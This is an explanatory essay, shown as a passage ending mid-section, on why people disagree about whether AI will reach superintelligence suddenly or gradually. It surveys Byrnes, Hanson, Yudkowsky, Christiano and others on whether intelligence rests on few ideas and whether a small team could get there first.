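# Sudden or gradual AI progress: why people disagree about breakthroughs

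## Two questions behind one disagreement

Researchers disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will reach and pass human ability. Some expect a gradual rise spread over many systems and companies, while others expect a sudden jump. In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level, or merely useful, to far beyond human ability.

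In the most abrupt forecast, a small team with modest resources finds a new method, and within weeks or months AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, was its best-known advocate. Steven Byrnes (2025) defends a similar forecast in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, expects the jump to come from a new paradigm, or broad approach to building AI. Large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) are one such paradigm. In his version, only the new paradigm is unimpressive before the jump. LLMs could be everywhere, and very capable, while the method that will overtake them is still limited to toy demonstrations. He guesses that once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and thirty more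 person-years of research, and at most two calendar years.

This is a minority view. Byrnes himself estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and that many of them find the old scenario funny. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) considers how well Yudkowsky understands how science works, and cites his expectation that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry.

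People can reject the scenario for different reasons. Some think general intelligence has too many parts for a single discovery to supply it. Others find a single discovery plausible but doubt that a small team would make it while a large, well-funded industry is looking for the same thing. A person can hold either doubt without the other, and different evidence would strengthen or weaken each.

### Jumps, speed and dates

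The usual definition of a jump comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a particular advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of the jump is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. In the group's example, computer chess ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress.

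Applying this definition takes judgement about how to extend the old trend and which measure to use. Any count that starts at zero jumps an infinite number of years ahead of trend when the first item appears, as the number of Xootr scooters did on the first day of production, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the subtler example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. IQ grows at the same rate in both years, but nobody living through the second would call it gradual.

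Progress can also be very fast without breaking from its trend. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years, which roughly follows one accelerating curve. The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a scale of millennia, though a single growth pattern can cover it. Progress in AI could be similar. Christiano's forecast, the best-known gradual one, is of this kind. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects a complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, which would be an upheaval by any ordinary standard. He calls this slow only by comparison with what Yudkowsky expects, and according to Alexander he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

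A separate question is when AI will reach a given level. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over that date, and it need not follow from their view about jumps. Byrnes expects about as sharp a takeoff as anyone does, but he says the new paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Someone who thinks LLMs will improve smoothly into AGI may well expect it sooner. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly this year therefore does not by itself favour a jump.

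### Before AGI and after it

The phrase "hard takeoff" is also ambiguous. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) introduced two terms to remove the ambiguity. "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that AI systems stay mostly inconsequential until an extremely capable one abruptly appears. "Explosive aftermath" is the hypothesis that AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki, a wiki on AI safety, describes sudden emergence as a discontinuity to AGI (*Sudden emergence*) and explosive aftermath as a discontinuity from AGI (*Explosive aftermath*).

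Garfinkel explains the difference at more length in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He borrows Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box" for a scenario in which the world has only narrow, specialised AI and then, over a day or perhaps a month, gains one machine with roughly the abilities of a person. He treats whether that machine would then quickly surpass us as a separate question. He says writers had argued about that second question at length, while often taking the brain in a box for granted.

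He contrasts this with what he calls smooth expansion, in which AI takes over more of the tasks that people do each year. Individual systems handle a wider range of work, plan further ahead and need less supervision. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already outperforms people at most of those things and many other very strong systems exist, so the arrival of the first "human-level" machine is hardly an event. Garfinkel also describes a possibility he takes from his colleague Eric Drexler, that specialised systems keep doing most of the work and very general ones never matter much.

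How much warning people get depends on whether progress is gradual or sudden. If it is gradual, they can extrapolate the trend, and they could learn what to fix from minor failures in weaker systems. The date of a sudden breakthrough, the "brain in a box", would be about as hard to predict as the date someone will prove a theorem.

What could make progress so fast? The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, offers a formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out as follows:

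rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a given amount of effort achieves little. The formula divides optimization power by recalcitrance, so progress can speed up either because the effort increases or because the job gets easier. It cannot predict a date, because nobody has an agreed unit for any of these quantities.

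Suppose effort is 100 and difficulty is 50, so intelligence rises by 2 units a year. If a researcher then finds a much better method that lowers difficulty to 1, the same effort raises intelligence by 100 units a year. This is discovery-driven progress, which doesn't require AI to help with its own development. Now suppose instead that no one finds such a method and difficulty doubles to 100, but AI systems join the research and raise total effort to 10,000. Intelligence again rises by 100 units a year. This is feedback-driven progress, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI.

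Bostrom allows for both. He suggests that the difficulty of improving AI could turn out to be very low if someone finds the last key insight when much else is ready. He also describes a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Past that point, effort grows with intelligence, and the outcome depends on how difficulty changes. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and progress continues at a steady pace, so feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the most controversial step in Bostrom's argument comes earlier, where he assumes that fast progress at human level must either explode or soon lead to crossover.

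Discovery and feedback correspond only loosely to sudden emergence and explosive aftermath. AI could become good at AI research while still poor at much else, in which case feedback would begin before AGI. Byrnes thinks one discovery would take AI from irrelevance through the human level to superintelligence. He argues that a forecast based on LLMs can reach a sharp takeoff only if difficulty is high and rising, and effort rises even faster. In his own forecast, difficulty is low across the whole range, and a sharp takeoff needs no special increase in effort. He agrees that AI would eventually speed up the research, but argues that the part people dispute would already be over by then.

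### What the small-team scenario needs

The dispute began with a scenario of discovery-driven progress, and the two doubts about that scenario can be stated as questions.

The size question is whether general intelligence rests on a few ideas or on very many separate ideas, skills and pieces of knowledge. Byrnes thinks it rests on a few. He thinks a compact learning method, a "core of intelligence", would produce general ability by itself, and he takes the human brain as proof that such a method exists. The small-group question is whether a small team with modest resources can make the decisive discovery before a large industry does. The standard sources for the answer "no" are the economist Robin Hanson and Christiano, who argue that valuable technologies mostly grow out of many modest innovations by many people.

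For the scenario to come true, few ideas must still be missing. This is a little weaker than saying that intelligence rests on few ideas, since it could rest on hundreds and researchers could already have all but one. A small group must then find the missing ideas before anyone else. The first working version must also be far ahead of everything else, which is easier to overlook.

That last requirement does not follow from the others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that some 30 pages could convey the core of a modern LLM, but the field still needed many years of research to get from there to current performance. He expects weak and expensive versions of any new paradigm to appear first, probably on very large computers and perhaps in combination with LLMs. AI Impacts calls the opposite idea "starting high". It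 objects that an invention that started high on anything important would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Such jumps are rare in the history of technology.

However, the first working version of a technology can be far ahead of what came before if the technology does nothing until all its parts are in place. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives nuclear weapons as the clearest example of such a threshold. It distinguishes this from thin competition, which affects who makes the breakthroughs rather than how far ahead the first version starts. So few people were trying to build early aircraft, for example, that one small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. According to the essay, competition in AI is unlikely to be thin, because success would be so valuable.

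The chance of the whole scenario is the chance that few ideas are missing, times the chance that a small group then finds them first, times the chance that its first working version is then far ahead. Two sceptics could give the same answer for different reasons, as these invented numbers show. Sceptic A thinks intelligence has very many parts, but that a small group could well be first if few ideas were missing, and assigns 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5. Sceptic B finds a simple missing idea quite plausible but expects a large company to find it first, and assigns 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5. Both arrive at 0.0125, or about 1%, so they seem to agree if they are asked only about the whole scenario.

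Suppose a tiny laboratory overtakes the whole industry on an important problem, and that this is five times as likely if small groups can win the race to AGI as it is if they cannot. By Bayes' rule, A's middle figure rises from 0.5 to about 0.83 and B's from 0.05 to about 0.21, which brings A's total to 2.1% and B's to 5.2%. Even complete proof that small groups can win would raise A's total only to 2.5%, but it would raise B's to 25%. Evidence that few ideas are missing would instead raise A's total a lot and B's hardly at all.

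In real estimates, the factors can depend on one another. If only one idea is missing, a large staff is perhaps less of an advantage in finding it, so an argument about size may also change a person's view of small groups.

The two sceptics also disagree once the question is no longer limited to a small team. If a large company could make the discovery too, and the chance that the first version is far ahead stays at one half, A gives a 2.5% chance of a sudden jump by anybody and B gives 25%. A rejects sudden progress almost entirely, while B rejects only the idea that a small team would produce it.

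Greenblatt's own estimates in the same comment thread show a similar but smaller gap. He gives about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a standard data-centre chip) will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that a group of any size will make a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that this will happen at any time before extreme superintelligence. Team size explains only part of the difference, because a two-year jump is a much lower bar than superintelligence in under two weeks.

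### Who stands where

Crossing the two questions gives four positions.

| | A small group gets there first | A large industry gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| **Few ideas** | Steven Byrnes | Scott Alexander (for the sake of argument) |
| **Very many ideas** | Empty: no clear holder | Robin Hanson |

Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008. According to Alexander's summary, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving technologies that built on one another over decades. Hanson later criticised Bostrom's book for supposing that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

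Scott Alexander's place in the table needs a qualification, because in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) he does not commit himself to the view that anything is missing. He grants it for the sake of argument to people who say LLMs can never become AGI, and asks what would happen next. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks, there would be a few months of confusion while the leading companies tried out new paradigms from existing proposals. One would work, and they would quickly give it the enormous computing power they had built up for LLMs. Progress would then resume from about where it had stopped. On this account, one missing idea would barely disrupt the overall trend, because the companies that adopted it would be the ones already in front.

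Christiano fits the table less well. He shares Hanson's doubts about small groups, but much of his case is about how far ahead a first version can start. He argues that if someone can build an impressive thing this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and that would already have been worth having. A person in any row of the table could accept this argument.

The combination in the empty cell is logically possible. Intelligence might need hundreds of separate ideas, and a small group might add the last few after industry and universities had published the rest. But the group would then need so few new ideas that its prospects would be much the same as if intelligence had been simple all along. Someone who held the position in its pure form would have to believe that a small team could work through a long list of undiscovered ideas faster than an industry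 with vastly more people.

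## Is general intelligence one idea or many? Arguments from brains and evolution

Most of the evidence on whether general intelligence rests on a few ideas or many comes from the human brain, the one system everybody accepts as generally intelligent. People who think it rests on a few point out that biology needed very little to produce it. Others reply that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to collect ideas, or that the brain is the wrong place to look because people learn most of their abilities from one another.

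### The case for a small core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues from facts about the brain and its evolution. One is the small size of the genome, which has to specify whatever method the brain uses to learn. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits a letter, and a commenter on the essay estimates that only about one megabyte of that codes for the brain. Evolution also had little time, since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has much the same structure everywhere, which Byrnes describes as 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He takes the whole sheet to be more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and comes to handle vision, language and reasoning.

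With essentially the same brain design, people invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. If every skill needed its own inherited mechanism, there would have been no selection pressure to evolve one for rocketry. A single general way of learning would explain how people developed all these skills.

Byrnes takes this as proof that such a method exists, and he thinks the state of neuroscience suggests that nobody has found it. Researchers have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A correct and complete theory could run as a program and do everything the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

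Byrnes therefore thinks that an AGI given a restaurant to run will learn the job much as a person would, without anyone having to do new research first. Many economists expect people to do fresh research each time AI enters a new line of work, while many of those who expect LLMs to become AGI think that AI will do this research instead. Greenblatt, in the comments on the essay, sees less of a difference, because he thinks the result is much the same if an AI can quickly and cheaply build a simulated restaurant and train on it.

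Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive version of the method to superintelligence would take zero to thirty person-years of research. This depends on what he counts as impressive, which is visibly intelligent work that LLMs cannot do, such as contributing to AI research in new ways or opening up large new markets. He expects most of the effort to come before that point, while the method is about as obscure as probabilistic programming, which has some enthusiasts and a few niche uses. By his estimate, researchers and AI systems in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, put in millions of person-years to make the same progress.

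Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need little further research to reach superintelligence once it becomes impressive. An LLM becomes useful quickly by imitating what people have written, then has trouble getting beyond what people know, whereas a brain-like system would have to build its abilities from nothing. He thinks any flaw serious enough to keep it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from using language or doing worthwhile intellectual work. Once it reached human level, developers could add neurons, run it faster, copy it, or merge what the copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers. He says anyone who expects slower progress must name something that would let the method become impressive and then hold it back through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be.

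### What the genome and the cortex leave open

The genome limits the size of the brain's design, but only loosely. Suppose a self-contained learning trick takes five kilobytes to write down, or two to three pages of program code. One megabyte has room for 200 such tricks, and the whole genome has room for 150,000. If the one-megabyte figure is right, the brain could easily have twenty separate inborn mechanisms of that size, but not 100,000. The commenter who offered the figure adds that even a design this small could take people a long time to decipher.

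The uniform look of the cortex is also weaker evidence than it seems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson points out that an ordinary program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its time on just 100 of them. A computer runs those lines over and over, but a brain works in parallel, so it would have to give 90% of its volume to them. Someone could then understand 90% of the brain by volume and still have little idea how the whole works, because the brain would also depend on many other parts that are small and rarely used.

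Even if the cortex runs one algorithm, AI may already have something similar. A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, suspects that the cortex builds much the same kind of predictive model of the world as an LLM. The important differences would then lie in the older parts of the brain beneath the cortex, and AGI might be an LLM with some additions.

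### The gap between chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky relies more on chimpanzees. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his exchanges with Hanson from 2008 onwards, he notes that chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and much of the layout of our brains, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. The physical difference behind this gap looks modest. Our brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and our prefrontal cortices about six times. Building a human brain doesn't seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee brain.

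Yudkowsky (2013) also argues from timing. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he observes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified". He concludes that better brains did not become drastically harder to find as brains improved, at least up to the human level, even for a process that can only make small blind changes.

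Intelligence could be easy to improve in this way without being a single idea, and Yudkowsky does not claim it is one. In the 2008 debate he attributes the gap to "a whole bag of design improvements", each of which made the next more likely. He guesses that getting better at modelling other individuals led to better models of oneself, which helped make language possible. Language led to politics, which favoured people who could outwit their rivals. Unlike Byrnes's argument, Yudkowsky's does not require the list of missing ideas to be short, only that each step bring a large gain.

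Surprisingly, Hanson prefers a single main cause. He told AI Impacts that many independent changes are unlikely to have happened in such a short time, so one of them probably mattered most. His candidate is cultural evolution, the accumulation of useful discoveries as people copy one another. He thinks it took only modest improvements in watching a neighbour, mapping the neighbour's movements onto one's own, and controlling the hands and mouth. Once these abilities passed a threshold, discoveries began to accumulate. In his view, a person who inherited none of these discoveries would not be much better than a chimpanzee.

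If humans surpassed chimpanzees mostly because better brains made each individual far more capable, AI researchers may find a similar series of large gains, but if the advantage came mostly from sharing knowledge, it may not repeat. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky recalls Hanson's answer that any improvement over chimpanzees was a "one-time gain" of this kind. LLMs already learn from a large part of what people have written, so AI may have made much of that gain.

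Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created one of their own. Byrnes mentions them for another purpose, but their case is evidence against the idea that people without inherited culture are little better than apes, since they rebuilt one of culture's most important tools themselves. They did it as a group, however, so the case is weaker evidence of what a single brain can do.

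Even if individual humans are vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees, AI might not make a similar jump, because evolution never selected for the ability to do science. It selected for short-term survival and social success, and AI Impacts doubts that humans outdid earlier hominids at those by an unusual margin. An ape halfway to doing physics would have gained nothing from it, so selection would not have favored keeping or improving that ability. Engineers do want machines that can do physics, and would welcome one that was halfway there. AI Impacts infers that someone aiming for human-like success could probably build a human-like but somewhat worse agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain.

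Byrnes also starts from the fact that evolution never selected for rocketry, but he infers that the ability must come from something general. Both inferences could be right, because AI Impacts is asking how suddenly an ability appears once somebody is working towards it, while Byrnes is asking how many separate mechanisms produce it.

### Many tools or one method

Hanson's main reason for thinking that intelligence is made up of many parts comes from industry, education and working life, and has little to do with apes. He told AI Impacts that most of the value in these areas lies in a great many specific tools and relatively little in the few general ones, and he expects the same of intelligence. He thinks other people expect something simpler because they picture a brilliant mathematician such as John von Neumann and suppose that about five things in his head worked better, rather than 100,000.

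In a 2010 essay that appears in the debate book, Hanson compares minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how people have organised activity there. Nobody understands at a deep level why it works so well, and a theory that explained it would be enormously valuable. Yet nobody fears that a small group will discover such a theory, build a perfect city and take over the world, because a city works well mostly by getting a lot of details right. Hanson thinks a mind is similar, because its parts depend on one another in so many ways that nobody could know enough to redesign the whole thing at once.

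Yudkowsky replied that details are worthless without the right method. His example was Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. He wrote in the debate that even if Cyc had a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon, he would fear it no more than a dictionary program. Hanson answered that computers could already do many things no chimpanzee can learn, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a reasonable place to start.

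Years later Yudkowsky found what he considered better evidence in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used one neural network and no human games, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that time. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program did better without it. Yudkowsky took this to show that the method mattered more than the content. Hanson replied that computing had gained one more powerful general tool, in addition to others such as sorting and linear regression, and that most real problems still called for complicated combinations of these tools.

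Go is an unusually favourable case for Yudkowsky's view. As *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out, a tiny program can predict exactly what any move will do to the board, so a learner can generate as much perfectly accurate practice as it needs. No such program exists for medicine or for running a company, where much of what people know came from long and expensive real-world experience.

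LLMs provide evidence for both sides. One fairly short and general design has learned law, chemistry and programming, which counts against the view that ability consists mainly of specialised tools. But it works because people had already written an enormous amount for LLMs to learn from, and Byrnes himself thinks almost all their power comes from imitating that writing.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

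Rejecting Hanson's picture doesn't require thinking that intelligence is one simple idea. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with a colleague, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. He means ideas about how to learn and think, whereas most of Hanson's tools are for particular jobs. He says evolution found these ideas by varying many features of brains at once, over an immense time, and selecting brains that developed capable minds through a lifetime of sensation, movement and thought. He thinks human researchers have few such ideas, and that the ones they have are not very impressive.

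He supports this with the weaknesses of the AI systems of the time. They did badly on truly novel problems, needed far more data than people do, and did much less with their knowledge than a human with the same knowledge could have. Benson-Tilsen's co-author agreed about all three weaknesses but doubted that they were fundamental. One reason was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, such models have reached the level of GPT-2, an LLM from 2019.

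Someone who attended a live version of the debate compared AI progress to whack-a-mole. Researchers fix one weakness and another appears, and human intelligence may rely on so many specific things that finding them all will take a long time. The co-author doubted that it would take long, because researchers can retry as often as they like and AI that becomes good enough at AI research could take over the work. A fast takeoff could then happen even if many ideas are still missing, but it would be driven by feedback from AI improving AI research.

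Evolution's long search can also suggest that current AI designs are missing very little. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, evolution arrived at similar general solutions in several distant lineages, and human researchers have since found the same ones: neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, the rule for adjusting beliefs in the light of evidence. If so, there is unlikely to be a radically better design left to find. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly argues that most of the gains in LLMs probably come from scale, because several newer architectures match the standard one without substantially beating it.

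A person can believe that intelligence has a simple core and still expect no breakthrough. AI Impacts separates two cases in its review of the "one algorithm" argument. If nobody has the algorithm yet, its discovery might cause a jump. If researchers already have it, the remaining work is mostly a matter of hardware and adjustment, which would ordinarily bring gradual progress. AI Impacts finds the argument weak even if the algorithm is still undiscovered, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are rare. To change its mind, it would need a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

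### Would weaker versions come first?

Even if the brain does use something important that AI lacks, Byrnes's estimate also requires the first impressive version to be almost finished. One commenter argues that evolution makes this unlikely. Evolution searches locally, generally keeping a change only if it helps the animals that have it. The brain's algorithm must therefore have grown out of many innovations, each useful at the time, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in about one step.

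The commenter imagines 20 innovations, an illustrative number, and notes that the genome could certainly hold that many. With some of them, researchers might have an AGI that was incredibly expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. They would then have to find the others, each of which could be difficult. The commenter grants that a single innovation might provide most of the value.

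However, researchers who copy a finished brain need not follow evolution's order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. According to the reply that uses this example, a rat's brain may already contain all the fundamental ideas. To make the brain larger, evolution then had to supply it with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas a programmer can make a program larger by changing one number and buying more chips.

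Byrnes agrees that early versions will be worse, but expects few people to be paying attention at that stage, because a brain-like system missing any essential part would do nothing that LLMs cannot already do. He also doesn't expect developers to get much from adding individual parts of the brain to LLMs. He thinks the missing idea is in the cortex, and that AI researchers already know about the other useful parts, such as feedback loops and several standard kinds of learning.

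The two sides are using different standards of usefulness. A mouse with half the innovations might do very well, since it competes with other mice, but an AI with half of them would have to compete with LLMs. As LLMs improve, a new system has to do more to impress anyone, so the gap between an impressive system and a superintelligent one shrinks. Byrnes's estimate is therefore small partly because he starts counting when the system is already impressive. He does not claim that developing the method from scratch would be easy. But if he is right about the step from impressive to superintelligent, people outside the field could get very little warning.

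Greenblatt doubts that the last stretch would be short. The core of LLMs fits into a 30-page guide, yet they took many years to develop, and he thinks the brain is much more complex than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. He suggests efficiency as the sort of bottleneck that Byrnes could not see. An early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks, and closing that gap would take time. Byrnes thinks one gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level system. Greenblatt expects that somebody with a far larger cluster would have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a chip.

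They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to give a brain-like system a head start by training it on huge amounts of human data. The system would then become useful earlier and at a lower level of ability, so its rise would be more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. An LLM that sees a reply during training will tend to produce the same reply in the same context. A smart person who hears something she doesn't understand will ask the speaker what he means. Byrnes expects that she would learn less if something in her brain made her repeat the speaker's words whenever the same situation came up. He thinks a brain-like system that also imitated would end up no better than an LLM, and probably worse.

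He makes an exception for prediction. Being able to predict what Bob would say does help Alice, as long as she isn't forced to say it herself. Greenblatt replies that the label makes no difference, because if human data helps the system at all, progress through the human range should be smoother. He adds that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things.

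Greenblatt has the stronger argument. A system that learns by prediction can use the same books and websites that LLMs use, and it can read far more of them than any person could. Byrnes would still be right if that reading were of little use until the learning method was nearly complete, but his example of Alice doesn't show this, because she already has a complete human brain.

### Short to state, slow to find

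The strongest evidence for a small core would be a single program that learned unrelated skills from its own experience, as people do, without anyone changing its code. Hanson told AI Impacts that his view could also shift if human and primate brains turned out to have very different architectures, though he understands researchers have not found such a difference. He also said he could be moved by an experiment on AI systems that varies the architecture separately from the effort put into the details. When he was an AI researcher, he thought papers credited the architecture in their diagrams with results that came mostly from hard work. A 10% improvement from better architecture would be consistent with his view, but a 100-fold improvement would mean that somebody could suddenly pull far ahead.

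If intelligence rests on many ideas, each advance should improve some abilities and leave others mostly unchanged. Each idea borrowed from the brain should make LLMs a little better, and AI programs should become more complicated as they become more capable. The argument that culture explains human success depends on comparisons with apes. AI Impacts wants to know whether individual humans are far better than apes on particular measures of thinking, and how much of our success comes from that rather than from sharing innovations.

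Further progress by LLMs is harder to interpret. Byrnes predicts that no LLM will ever found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about what LLMs lack, but we still wouldn't know whether general intelligence has a simple core. The LLM might have succeeded because it already used such a core, or because it had absorbed an enormous amount of human content.

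Even a simple idea can take a long time to find. Byrnes compares the missing method to a mathematical proof, which may look elegant in hindsight even though people failed to find it for decades. He also gives the example of causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. People were widely confused about it for decades, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple and elegant framework.

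A simple idea can take effect gradually, as the years of work on LLMs show. Many ordinary parts can also produce a sudden effect, as in the first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky describes in the debate. Enrico Fermi's team built it in 1942 from 57 layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would die out with 56 layers and could sustain itself with 57, although there was nothing special about the last one.

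## Can a small group get there first? Arguments from the economics of innovation

Suppose general intelligence rests on a few ideas, and one of them is still missing. Hanson and Christiano give reasons to expect a large industry to find it. They argue from how people invent things in general rather than from how brains work, so most of their arguments would apply equally well to other technologies, such as batteries.

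### Big steps and small ones

Hanson expects AI to change the world quickly once it can replace most human workers, but he doubts that one project will be far ahead of all the others when that happens. He thinks the main reason to expect such a lead would be if progress in AI were unusually "lumpy", meaning that most of the total gain comes from a few large innovations. *Lumpiness*, an Issawiki page about his use of the word, quotes his explanation that a team with a big lump "might jump way ahead of the other teams".

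When progress comes from a few big discoveries, luck alone can put one team far ahead of equally skilled rivals. Suppose ten equally good teams keep their results secret and together make 1,000 equal improvements a year. Each team finds about 100, and the luckiest perhaps 115. If the same total gain came from ten big discoveries a year, the teams would average one each, but the luckiest would typically find two or three, and three or four teams would find none.

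Hanson says that a vast literature on innovation finds that most of its value comes from many small steps, and that computer science and AI have followed this pattern so far. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons. He did not count AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence against his view, because a single big advance, like a single big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen. Two such advances in a row would have changed his view more.

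In 2018 Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they would not. He acknowledged that the test could fail if citations depend on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on how big an advance it is, because every field would then look alike however lumpy it is, but he thought that unlikely.

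A more basic problem is that ordinary *lumpiness* may already be enough for one team to pull away, since a few papers collect a large share of the citations in every field. Hanson's test only compares AI with other fields, so it cannot settle this. The page also points out that small insights can have little effect until one more makes the rest work, like a missing gear. Progress would then jump even though no single insight was large. This weakens Hanson's case against jumps more than his case against small teams. If the earlier insights are public, many teams will be missing only the last one at the same time, and the team with the most people looking has the best chance of finding it.

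### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, compares two pictures of how AGI might arrive, a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration across many people, and argues that the acceleration is more likely. He defended the essay in a long written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), and in several later exchanges. Put together, his argument goes roughly like this:

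1. If a technology would obviously be very valuable, many people will work on it and try many approaches.
2. When many people work on something, they use up the easy improvements early, and somebody builds a slightly worse version before anybody builds the full one.
3. The slightly worse version is nearly as valuable, so it makes money, draws in more investment and changes the world itself.
4. Very capable AI would obviously be very valuable.

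The decisive system will therefore probably be a modest improvement on systems that a large industry already has, so a small group has little chance of surprising anyone.

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on how many ideas it takes to build intelligence. He presents its steps as descriptions of what usually happens, so its conclusion is only probable. He has estimated a 10–20% chance of a world as extreme as the one Yudkowsky imagines.

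The third step is about incentives. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano thinks that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world, to earn six months of enormous profits. Similarly, he argues that if a system can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier another system could do it in a month, and that system would have reached superintelligence first.

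The second step is that it is hard to beat people who are already trying. Christiano agrees that individual projects often improve enormously when their researchers learn a trick such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. He doesn't expect this to happen at the front of a crowded field, because the leading projects already use every trick of that kind. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI became decisive. He said he would be less confident if research spending leapt from a total of $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because nobody would have had time to find the easy gains.

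Christiano thinks DeepMind could make a big jump in Go because hardly anyone had invested in the game before, and individual programmers had set the previous records. In *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, a follow-up discussion that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined, he estimates that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, the rating system for chess and Go. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and generous scoring, he settled on about 10 years, double his first guess. However, the team that made the jump was a large laboratory funded by Google.

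### When the earlier version is missing

Yudkowsky accepts that something weaker nearly always comes first, but denies that its effects must be nearly as large. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, with all but one of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes didn't fly 80% slower. A slightly worse AI might also exist without exciting anyone, in which case it would not persuade a board to spend $100 million on a bigger version.

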